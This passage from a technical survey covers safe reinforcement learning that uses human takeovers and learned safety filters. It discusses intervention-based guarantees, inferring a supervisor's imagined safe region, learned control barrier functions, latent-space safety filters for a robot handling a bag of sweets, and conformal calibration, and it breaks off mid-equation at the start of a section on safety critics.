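RLSF assumes that someone has already set the budget. Low and Kumar learn it along with the cost, from one label per run that shows whether the total cost exceeded an unknown limit. At each step, their model multiplies the probability that the run is still safe by a factor between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm of that factor is the step's cost. Requiring about 90% of runs to be safe gives a budget of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$. A step that halves the probability of safety has a cost of 0.69, more than six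 times the budget.

Average costs stayed below the hidden limit of 25 in all twelve tasks. One car task took about 4,000 labelled runs, compared with 7,500 for RLSF, but a point-robot task took 5,800, compared with 3,200 for RLSF. The learned cost peaked just after a run's total passed 25, so the model assigned most of the cost to violations around the limit, although earlier ones had contributed just as much to the total. As with RLSF, a script supplied the labels.

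### A guarantee when an algorithm intervenes

EGPO needs its constraint because the agent keeps earning reward after a takeover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) removes that later reward by ending the episode at the intervention in the learner's data. A backup policy steers the real system to safety, but the data contain a reward of −1 for the intervention and nothing afterwards. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these data without a multiplier.

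The intervener is an algorithm that knows which states count as failures. Let $F(s,a)$ be its estimate of the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy acts from then on, and $F(s,\mu)$ the same estimate if the backup policy $\mu$ acts straight away. The algorithm intervenes when

$$F(s,a) - F(s,\mu) > \tau,$$

so it compares the action with what the backup could achieve. If the backup can't help either, the rule lets the agent carry on, whereas a rule based on $F(s,a)$ alone would keep interrupting to no purpose.

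In any state, the action with the lowest $F$ is at least as safe as the backup, so the rule always permits at least one action. All ordinary rewards are at least zero. A learner can therefore always do better by choosing a permitted action than by triggering an intervention, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so the best policy never triggers one.

Real learners only get near the best policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's shortfall in the modified problem, $\pi^*$ any policy used for comparison, such as the best safe one, and $P(\pi^*)$ the discounted probability that the rule would interrupt it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $F$ is a suitably conservative estimate, the learned policy $\hat\pi$, running without the intervener, satisfies

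$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{failure probability} \le F_0 + \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where $F_0$ is the estimated failure probability of the backup from the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. If the rule would interrupt the best policy with probability 0.01, the learner loses at most 2 points plus $\varepsilon$. If the probability is 0.5, the bound is 100 and promises nothing.

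The safety bound is useful only when the tolerance $\tau$ and the shortfall $\varepsilon$ are both very small. A $\tau$ of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. The shortfall is in units of reward, so a learner within half a percent of the maximum return has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the theorem allows it to fail half the time. A larger penalty reduces the effect of $\varepsilon$. In the paper's more general result, a penalty of size $R$ replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/R$ in the safety bound and $2/(1-\gamma)$ with $R + 1/(1-\gamma)$ in the performance bound. With $R = 100$, the 0.5 shrinks to 0.005 and the performance bound stays the same, provided the larger penalty doesn't make learning harder.

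In a simulation where a running "cheetah" had to keep one of its links within a height range, Wagener and colleagues' method led to orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than standard constrained methods. One version, which used a simple rule based on the link's predicted height, had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule left the agent no permitted action in some states, so the agent may have learned to collect reward first and accept the penalty later.

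Human supervisors, such as the one who takes over from any car still moving 4 m from the wall, can easily create the same situation. Penalising her takeovers may still teach the car to slow down earlier, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

### What the 2025 and 2026 systems changed

Several newer systems use the multiplier to decide how closely the agent should follow its teacher. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a teacher program takes over when the safety cost, calculated from the gap in seconds to nearby traffic, exceeds a threshold that adapts to the student's recent safety record. The multiplier controls how strongly the teacher's judgement of an action affects the student's value estimates, so guidance fades as the constraint becomes easier to meet. In simulated lane changes, this cut the crash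 ratio by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9% compared with a standard Lagrangian method. The cost is a hand-written formula, so the system doesn't learn the safety rule from the takeovers.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* puts a constraint on every state instead of one on the whole episode. The robot's action $a_r(s)$ has to stay close to the human's average action $a_h(s)$:

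$$\|a_r(s) - a_h(s)\| \le k\,\sigma_h(s),$$

where $\sigma_h(s)$ is the spread of the human's actions there and $k$ is a constant. A network learns a separate multiplier for each state. Where people act consistently, the robot has to imitate them. Where their actions vary, it can rely more on its own value estimates. On real robots, the method reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed, a leading method that mixes human corrections into the robot's training data without such a constraint.

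That choice of bound is questionable for safety. People's actions varied most in the steps that required precision, so the constraint is loosest where a small error may do the most damage. People can also make the same mistake consistently.

Other recent driving research builds on proxy value propagation, which *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes as encoding human intentions in a value function that guides the agent. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) develops a version that learns distributions of values. The paper measures human effort by the share of training data that came from the human, and counts collisions separately. The separate count helps show whether a falling takeover rate means that the agent has become safer or only that the supervisor has become more tolerant.

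## Recovering the safe region a supervisor has in mind

A robot can cause fewer takeovers without becoming any safer if it avoids the places where its supervisor gets nervous. McPherson and colleagues sought this effect so that a person supervising several robots would waste less attention on false alarms. In their model, the supervisor judges safety by imagining how the robot will move, and the imagined robot may turn or brake differently from the real one. To recover the region she treats as safe, the algorithm has to find the imagined robot that best explains where she stepped in. MILE also uses a mental model, but of the robot's choices rather than its physics.

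### How close the robot will come to failure

The model relies on reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can get to from which others. It starts with the failure set, also called the keep-out set. A payoff function $l(x)$ is negative inside this set and positive outside it, and is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state $x$ is then

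$$V(x) = \max_{u}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state that the robot reaches after time $t$ if it starts at $x$ and uses the controls $u$. The robot does its best to stay away from the obstacle, and $V$ measures how close it comes anyway. The safe set is the set of states where $V(x) \ge 0$. The full theory adds a disturbance, such as wind, that pushes the robot towards failure as hard as it can.

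For the car approaching the wall, the value is the distance $d$ minus the stopping distance at speed $v$ with braking strength $b$:

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with the sign reversed. At 2 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s², the value is 2 at 4 m from the wall, 0 at 2 m and −0.5 at 1.5 m. A level set contains all the states with a given value. The level set $V=0$ is the boundary of the safe set, and from any state on $V=1$, full braking would leave 1 m to spare. The level set $V=1$ includes the states 1.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, 3 m at 2 m/s and 5.5 m at 3 m/s.

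A robot can protect itself by driving as it likes while $V$ is positive and switching to the safest control when $V$ reaches zero. McPherson and colleagues' idealised supervisor follows the same rule, except that she calculates the value from the dynamics she imagines and steps in when it falls to a level $\mu$ above zero.

Few systems have such a simple formula. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends computing $V$ on a grid when the system has few state variables and known equations of motion, and learning an approximation when it has many. The grid grows quickly with each added variable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) used 200 points for each of three variables, or 8 million states. A fourth variable at the same resolution would make it 1.6 billion.

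### Finding the brakes she imagines

Supervisors don't always step in at the same level, because they misjudge distances and their reaction times vary. Let $y_i$ be the value of the state at the $i$-th intervention, according to a candidate model of the dynamics. McPherson and colleagues assume that these values are normally distributed with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Models of human choice more often use the Boltzmann distribution, in which higher-value actions are more likely. Scobee (2020) explains in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under this distribution, the supervisor would be most likely to step in as early, and as far from the obstacle, as possible.

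For $p$ independent interventions, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L = -\frac{p}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}(y_i-\mu)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the sample mean and the sample variance:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} y_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}(y_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

With these estimates, the last term of the log-likelihood equals $-p/2$ for every candidate, so the best score a candidate can reach is

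$$\log L^* = -\frac{p}{2}\big(\log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)+1\big).$$

The most likely candidate is therefore the one whose value function varies least across the intervention points. The algorithm computes the value functions for a library of candidates in advance, then picks the one with the least variation.

Suppose the car's real brakes can slow it at 1 m/s², and the supervisor takes over four times (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores her reaction time). The two candidate braking rates are 1 m/s² and 0.5 m/s².

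| Speed | Distance at takeover | Value with brakes of 1 m/s² | Value with brakes of 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 m/s | 4.4 m | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 m/s | 4.8 m | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 m/s | 9.7 m | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Mean | | 2.85 | 0.60 |
| Variance | | 2.29 | 0.025 |

The assumption of weak brakes explains the data about 8,400 times better. The supervisor seems to think the brakes are half as strong as they are, and to want 0.6 m to spare. A car that stays within her safe region while travelling at 2 m/s would start braking with 4.6 m left, although it needs only 2 m to stop.

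The two takeovers at 2 m/s would not have been enough to show this. At a single speed, changing the assumed braking strength shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged. A supervisor who knows the brakes but wants a wide margin then looks the same as one who distrusts the brakes and wants a narrow margin. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) faced a similar ambiguity in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* when they inferred people's beliefs about physics from their actions, and they reduced it by watching people perform several different tasks.

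The candidates' values also have to be on the same scale. Dividing one candidate's values by ten would cut their variance by a factor of a hundred and could get that candidate selected, even though its safe set would not change.

A bigger limitation is that the estimator uses only the points where the supervisor intervened. Suppose she had watched a car approach at 3 m/s until it was 6 m from the wall, without intervening. With the weak brakes, the value there is −3, so she should have intervened long before. This is strong evidence against the weak-brakes candidate, but the estimator doesn't use it. Scobee acknowledges a related problem, that the method gains information only when the supervisor thinks things are going badly.

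### Eleven people and three teams of robots

McPherson and colleagues recruited twelve people aged 18 to 29 to supervise simulated robots that drove at a constant speed and could only steer. In the first phase, each person drove a robot with the keyboard for a minute to get a feel for it. In the second, they watched a robot head towards an obstacle and chose when to step in. The algorithm then fitted a safe region to each person's choices, using candidate regions that assumed different maximum turning rates. For the one person whose data the paper plots, the best candidate assumed three quarters of the robot's true maximum rate, and therefore a turning circle a third wider.

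In the third phase, each person supervised three teams of robots that crossed a screen with ten obstacles on it. A robot noticed an obstacle in only 80% of encounters. The person had to spot the other cases from the robot's motion and remove the obstacle, which cost half as many points as a crash. The teams differed in where a robot began to avoid an obstacle that it had noticed:

- Standard robots waited until the edge of the true safe set.
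- Learned robots turned at the edge of the person's own fitted region.
- Conservative robots used the true dynamics but treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

The Learned robots should be easier for a supervisor to interpret. If a robot that has noticed an obstacle always turns before leaving the supervisor's safe region, then a robot that leaves the region can't have noticed the obstacle. An ideal supervisor would raise no false alarms, meaning they would never remove an obstacle that every nearby robot had noticed and would have avoided.

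Real supervisors' judgments are noisy, so some false alarms should remain. McPherson and colleagues predicted how many by calculating what share of the 440 interventions in the second phase occurred at points that each team's robots would still drive through.

| Team | False alarms per trial | Relative to Standard | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
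| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

Across eleven people, the drop from Standard to Learned was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the model predicted its size well. A Learned robot turns at the person's average level, so it still drives through about half of the points where that person would step in. McPherson and colleagues note that turning two standard deviations earlier would avoid over 97% of them, but they did not test this.

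The study does not show that fitting a region to each person is worth the effort. The Conservative robots caused fewer false alarms than the Learned ones, although the difference was not significant. People did not trust the Learned robots significantly more than the Standard ones (p = 0.21), and they showed no preference between Learned and Conservative robots (p = 0.8). The team had expected people to prefer the Learned robots, which took shorter detours than the Conservative ones for nine of the eleven participants. The team suggests that people cared more about whether they could understand what the robots were doing than about short routes. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. But on this evidence, a designer could get the same benefit by doubling the size of the obstacles, with no data from the supervisor.

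The paper also gives no figures for the collisions the team counted, so it is unclear whether people who raised fewer false alarms missed more real dangers.

### Stepping in while there is still time

Of the 440 interventions in the second phase, 397 (90%) happened inside the true safe set, where the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. A classifier trained to mark all 440 states as "failure is now unavoidable" would learn from mostly wrong labels.

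People may still have been right to step in. A supervisor who can only steer has to act while steering can still prevent a collision, so a good supervisor would make all her interventions inside the safe set. The position of an early intervention also doesn't show whether it was a false alarm. The other 43 interventions are more worrying, because by then no steering could have prevented a collision. In the third phase, a supervisor who intervened too late could still save the robot by deleting the obstacle, which would be impossible with a real wall.

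Drivers on real roads also tend to take over early. Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and looked at takeovers in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. The lowest time to collision in the five seconds before the driver-assistance system switched off had a median of 12.8 seconds. Some takeovers came much later. In a separate review of safety-critical cases, 323 involved rapid closing on the vehicle ahead, and in 40% of these the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

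*InterScenes* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded assisted driving in dense Shanghai traffic, mostly at rush hour. The median of the lowest time to collision was about 1 second in episodes with a takeover and 3 seconds in other interactions. Some drivers still took over while they had plenty of room, and one explained afterwards that they had anticipated how the situation would develop. The share of early interventions varies with the setting, so the 90% from the robot study should not serve as a general correction factor.

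### Supervisors who expect too much of the robot

McPherson and colleagues assume a cautious supervisor, so their estimator can rule out any belief that overrates the robot's agility. It considers only candidates whose safe sets lie inside the true one, and only levels $\mu$ of zero or more. Without such a restriction, a car that copied a supervisor who overrates its brakes could start braking too late to avoid the wall.

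Instead of applying this restriction, the team excluded anyone whose fitted region was not at least as cautious as the true safe set, which presumably explains why they analysed eleven people rather than twelve. The results therefore describe only supervisors who fit the assumption. They don't show how common other supervisors are, or whether the restricted estimator would work for them.

There is some evidence that people overestimate what machines can do. Reddy and colleagues had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players crashed often and acted as if gravity were weaker than it was. The physics that best explained their actions ran slower than the game's. Reddy and colleagues also cite older research in which people underestimated the effects of inertia. A supervisor who does this will expect a car to stop sooner than it can. But the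 players were controlling a fast, unfamiliar game, and someone who only has to judge when to step in may be more careful.

A reaction delay can also make a supervisor look overconfident when she is not. Suppose she knows that the brakes can slow the robot at 1 m/s² and decides to act with 2 m to spare, but needs half a second to reach the pedal. At speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, she takes over at 2, 3 and 5 m. With the true brakes, the values at these points are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. With brakes of 1.25 m/s², they are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.4, which vary much less, so the estimate would wrongly imply that she overrates the brakes. The error arises because the robot travels farther during the delay at higher speeds. All the robots in the study drove at the same speed, which should have limited this error.

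Applying the restriction requires knowing the robot's true dynamics. An engineer who knows them can already compute the true safe set, and that calculation keeps the robot safe. The interventions only add caution to match what the supervisor will tolerate. If nobody knows the dynamics, the safety of the learned region depends on how accurately the supervisor understands them.

Interventions depend on the dynamics the supervisor imagines. If the car's brakes wear out without her knowing, she will keep stepping in at the old distances, and the fitted region won't change. Demonstrations don't have quite the same weakness, because the expert has to avoid failure under the real dynamics, which therefore shape the data. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a constraint learned from an expert's safe driving recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable.

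## Control barrier functions and safety filters fitted to data

A crude safety filter for a car applies full braking only at the edge of the safe set. A control barrier function (CBF) allows a gentler filter that intervenes earlier and changes each action as little as possible.

### The smallest change that is enough

A CBF is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, at least one available action $u$ must satisfy

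$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all, so a car that obeys the condition never crosses the edge. If the agent intends the action $u_0$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u-u_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

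An action that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

For the car approaching a wall, let $h$ be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $d - v^2/2$ at the maximum braking of 1 m/s². The distance shrinks at rate $v$, and braking at $u$ reduces the speed at rate $u$, so $\dot h = v(u-1)$. At 3 m and 2 m/s, $h$ is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ becomes $2(u-1) \ge -1$, or $u \ge 0.5$. A learner that would otherwise keep its speed must therefore brake at 0.5 m/s², half the maximum.

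The constant $\alpha$ controls how early the filter acts. At 2 m/s, the filter starts braking at 4 m if $\alpha$ is 1 and at 3 m if $\alpha$ is 2. If $\alpha$ is very large, it doesn't brake until 2 m and then brakes fully, like the crude filter.

The supervisor in the same example took over at 3 m. Subtracting 1 m moves the barrier there, giving $h = d - v^2/2 - 1$. At 3 m and 2 m/s, $h$ is now 0 and the condition requires the full 1 m/s² of braking, which leaves no reserve. If the filter is switched on when the car is at 2.9 m, it requires 1.05 m/s², more than the brakes can provide.

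The region fitted in the previous section makes a better barrier. The supervisor in that section assumed the brakes were half as strong as they really are and wanted 0.6 m to spare, which gives $h = d - v^2 - 0.6$. At 2 m/s the edge of the region is at 4.6 m, and the filter needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s² to keep the car from crossing it. If the car does cross the edge, harder braking can still bring it back.

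Filters also affect what an agent can learn. At 3 m, the filter changes proposals to brake at 0 and at 0.3 m/s² to the same 0.5 m/s², so the agent never finds out which was worse. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid this by executing a weighted average of the agent's action and a safe one, with more weight on the safe one as risk rises. Their safe controller comes from control theory and uses no human data.

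### A certificate from an expert's driving

Unlike the car, most systems have no simple formula for $h$. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn $h$ from the states and actions of an expert who behaves safely. They assume the designer knows the equations of motion and can say which states are failures.

They first draw a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each expert state. Together the balls form the region that the data cover, which must not contain any failures. They then put a thin layer around this region, take samples from it, and look for the function $h$ with the smallest norm that meets three constraints:

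| Where it applies | Constraint | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Expert states some way from the layer | $h \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$ | The safe set is not empty |
| Samples in the layer | $h \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ | The safe set stays inside the data |
| Expert state-action pairs | $\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ | A suitable action exists |

The margins $\gamma$ extend the constraints to points between the samples. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and is $-0.3$ or lower at a sample, it is negative at every point less than $0.3/L$ from that sample. The samples therefore have to be dense enough that every point in the layer is that close to one. The other two constraints need the same kind of density, and the third also needs a limit on how fast $\dot h + \alpha h$ changes with the state. If these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that $h$ is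 a valid CBF on the region the data cover.

Robey and colleagues checked every condition for a system with two state variables. Each point in the layer was within 0.033 of a sample and the margin was 0.3, so the slope of $h$ there had to stay below 9. The slopes they computed after training were small enough.

But $h$ must rise from negative to positive over some distance to avoid becoming too steep, so expert states near the layer are exempt from the first constraint. In this test, the data filled a ring, and the certified safe set was a narrower ring with about half the area. The true safe set was unbounded, so the certificate covered only a small part of it.

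As with the grids used in reachability analysis, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a second test, with six variables, two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, and the team trained a neural network with penalties in place of strict constraints. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller in one version and from people playing a browser game in the other. Both learned barriers kept the aircraft apart for every head-on starting position tried. This is good evidence but not a certificate, because the only general way the team knew to bound how fast a network's gradient changes was to sample it after training.

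### Boundary samples without crashes

The unsafe samples don't need actions, so a computer can generate them across the layer, on a grid or at random, and no crashes are needed to collect them. In the aircraft test, the team sampled states in which the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the minimum distance.

Like other constraints learned from demonstrations, a layer of unsafe samples around the data also forbids harmless states that the expert never visited. Robey and colleagues don't require unsafe samples in regions that the certified set encloses, because a path from such a region to a failure would have to cross the certified set, where the filter can stop it.

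Takeovers could supply some of the data that demonstrations lack. The paper advises experts to demonstrate moving away from the unsafe set, since such actions make the third constraint easier to meet with a smooth $h$. A good driver rarely gets close enough to danger to demonstrate this, but a supervisor does it whenever she rescues a learner. The steps where she doesn't intervene would add states an expert would never visit, and the steps just before a takeover would mark a boundary that a person chose.

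Human takeovers would not supply enough samples for the theorem. A ten-minute drive with three takeovers leaves most of the boundary unmarked, so a grid would still have to fill the gaps. Late takeovers would also label some steps as safe when a crash is already certain.

The third constraint can expose some of these errors, because $h$ can't go from positive to negative along a path that obeys it. If the log continues until the car hits the wall, and the wall has a negative label, no function can satisfy all the constraints. If an emergency stop ended the run earlier, this conflict wouldn't appear in the data. Training with penalties would produce a function even when the constraints conflict, with some loss left over.

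Robey and colleagues' filter needs the equations of motion while the system runs to compute $\dot h$. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, remove this need with a function that scores each state-action pair, where a score of zero or less means the action is safe. EIL's score has a threshold too, but every action the state-action barrier permits must also lead to a state where it permits another action. EIL doesn't check this, so its score may permit an action that leaves the car no way to stop.

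### Filters for spilled sweets

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter that works from camera images, because failures such as sweets falling out of a bag are hard to write as equations. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a set of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state.

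A robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The team recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 runs in which an operator picked up the bag safely, and 150 runs in which sweets spilled. They hand-labeled the images that showed a failure and trained a classifier on the world model's latent states. They then used reachability analysis on the model's predictions to identify the states from which a spill was unavoidable.

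Labelling an image is easier than supervising because the person only has to recognise a failure that has already happened, while the world model predicts future ones. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function detected it at step 14, when they began to tip. The method needs recorded failures, which are easy to collect in tasks with sweets but unacceptable in tasks involving pedestrians.

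The finished filter also overrode a human operator, blocking a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag and slowing side-to-side movements. In the simulated task, it reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that even a perfectly computed filter would offer assurance only with respect to its training data. When they trained a world model for a car on data without right turns, the filter erred on the side of caution, treating states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses a more dangerous gap, where the training data contain no examples of the robot entering the failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the constraint without retraining by providing an image of what the robot should avoid.

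### Why a yes-or-no classifier makes a poor barrier

The Skittles filter switches abruptly between the robot's own action and the safest one. It prevents spills, but it can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. A CBF could instead steer the robot towards a safe way of doing the task. In discrete time steps, the condition is

$$V(\text{next state}) \ge \beta\, V(\text{present state}),$$

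where $V$ is the safety value and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.9$, one step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that the earlier value functions did not work well in this condition, because their classifier was trained only on yes-or-no labels. Suppose a classifier gives the car −1 when it is touching the wall and +1 otherwise. The value is then +1 wherever full braking can still prevent a crash. At 3 m and 2 m/s, keeping speed and braking hard both lead to a state with value +1, so the filter permits both. At 2 m the value is about to drop to −1 and only full braking is left, so the filter again switches abruptly from not intervening to braking fully. If the distance to the wall replaces the classifier, the value falls gradually from 2 at 4 m to 0 at 2 m.

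The paper proves that the slope of the value function is at most proportional to the slope of the classifier's output, provided the dynamics don't magnify differences between states too much. A smooth output is therefore enough for a smooth value function. The paper concludes that smoothness is also necessary, but an upper bound doesn't prove this, though the paper's car simulation does show that a steep output makes the filter work poorly.

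The first remedy adds a penalty to the classifier's training. The classifier still has to separate safe states from failures, but the penalty keeps its slope close to a chosen constant along straight lines between the two kinds of state. This needs no extra labels. The second remedy changes the data for the value function, which had come only from a cautious safety policy. That policy might never grasp the bag, so the value function had little data on grasps. The team drew half of the new data from the task policy. While the robot runs, the filter scores thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and, among those that meet the condition, picks the one closest to the robot's intended action.

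In the robot experiment, the task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each filter was tested in 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

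The switching filter also used the smoother classifier but still stalled, so the gain required both the smooth classifier and the CBF. Most of the gain came from the starting position where the policy always chose an unsafe grasp. From there, the new filter produced a safe lift in every trial, and the switching filter in one out of ten. Sixty trials without a spill are encouraging, but a filter with a true spill rate of 5% would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. The method has no formal guarantee, because the latent states, predictions and values are all learned approximations.

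### Filters fitted to people's judgements

Most of this literature uses expert demonstrations or labelled failures, and none of the barriers described here was learned from a log of takeovers. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning barriers from demonstrations all need recorded actions and an unsafe set specified in advance. Its method needs neither, but it still learns from observed behaviour rather than interventions.

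*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the data most similar to interventions. A person ends each run when it becomes unsafe, like an emergency stop. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares new states with the recorded ones, and a warning switches the robot to a backup mode. The method guarantees how much of the unsafe region the warnings cover, but the person defined that region by deciding when to stop.

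*Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings instead. An inner loop trains a policy behind a safety filter, or shield, with adjustable strictness. An outer loop shows people examples of the policy's behaviour and adjusts the strictness based on their feedback. The team tested this on a simulated lunar lander and, in two user studies, on a mobile robot moving among people.

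The designer chooses the form of the rule, and the ratings set a single number $\theta$. According to the lecture slides of one of the authors, Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, $\theta$ is the maximum engine power for the lander and the minimum distance to people for the robot. Each rating, from "very unsafe" to "very safe", translates into a suggested value. If the current estimate has mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and $n$ suggestions have mean $\bar x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new mean is

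$$\hat\mu = \frac{\mu_\theta/\sigma_\theta^2 + n\bar x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_\theta^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the engine limit is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and four suggestions, each with a variance of 0.04, average 0.8. Both sources then have equal weight, and the new limit is 0.85.

With simulated raters, the limit still converged when half of the feedback was random, although it took more episodes. This makes sense because random ratings on a symmetric scale average out to "fine", which leaves the limit where it is. But if raters share a bias, such as underestimating how far the robot needs to stay from people, their errors don't average out, and more ratings increase the system's confidence in the wrong distance.

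Pek also describes shields built from non-experts' corrections. After a failure, the robot lists what it did, and a person suggests a remedy, such as chopping an onion when no chopped onion is available, or never driving onto a carpet. The shield then replaces or forbids the action.

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) applies human judgement directly to a CBF. It starts with a controller that is provably safe but too cautious, relaxes its safety requirements, and uses people's preferences to choose the parameters. *POLAR* (2022) describes the use of this approach on a four-legged robot and presents it as preserving the safety guarantees, which is hard to reconcile with relaxing the requirements those guarantees depend on.

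### Which guarantees survive noisy labels

He and colleagues show that a CBF proof of safety can still hold when a function learned from an expert controller has errors, provided the errors have a known upper limit and the constraints are tightened to allow for them. Their reinforcement learning version has no such limit and no guarantee, and a supervisor's mistakes have no known limit either.

Conformal calibration, which gives a statistical guarantee, has weaker requirements. Suppose a filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. Take $n$ unsafe actions not used in training, sort their scores from low to high, and set the threshold to the $k$-th score, where $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order, so the chance that the filter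 allows it is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.02$, 49 unsafe actions are enough.

The bound holds for any score, but a poor score makes the filter refuse more safe actions. The bound covers only the hazards that people label. If they recognise 90% of the true hazards, then in the worst case the filter accepts 2% of those and all of the rest, or 11.8% of all true hazards. False alarms also weaken the bound. If half of the actions labelled unsafe are harmless, the filter may accept up to 4% of the truly dangerous ones among them.

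Even with correct labels, a filter can meet the bound and still accept many hazards of one kind, because the bound is an average over all hazards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated ball had to get through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state omitted it. A filter trained on this latent state met the 2% target by accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. A separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, lowered that figure to 2.9%. It also reduced the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 16%, and the planner reached 72% of its goals instead of 39%.

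Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left it to future work to extend the bound to actions that a planner proposes. An agent that learns behind the filter would be harder to handle, because training can drive it towards the hazards that the filter misses, as in Road Runner, and the calibration data may contain few of those hazards.

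## Safety critics trained on failures and on takeovers

A control barrier function indicates whether the agent can still avoid failure by some course of action. A safety critic estimates how likely failure is if the agent takes a particular action and then follows its usual policy. Researchers have trained critics on failures, such as crashes and falls, and on takeovers by a supervisor. A good supervisor prevents most crashes, so a critic trained only on failures has few examples to learn from.

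### From a crash back to earlier actions

Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the run. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic for a policy $\pi$ by the Bellman equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

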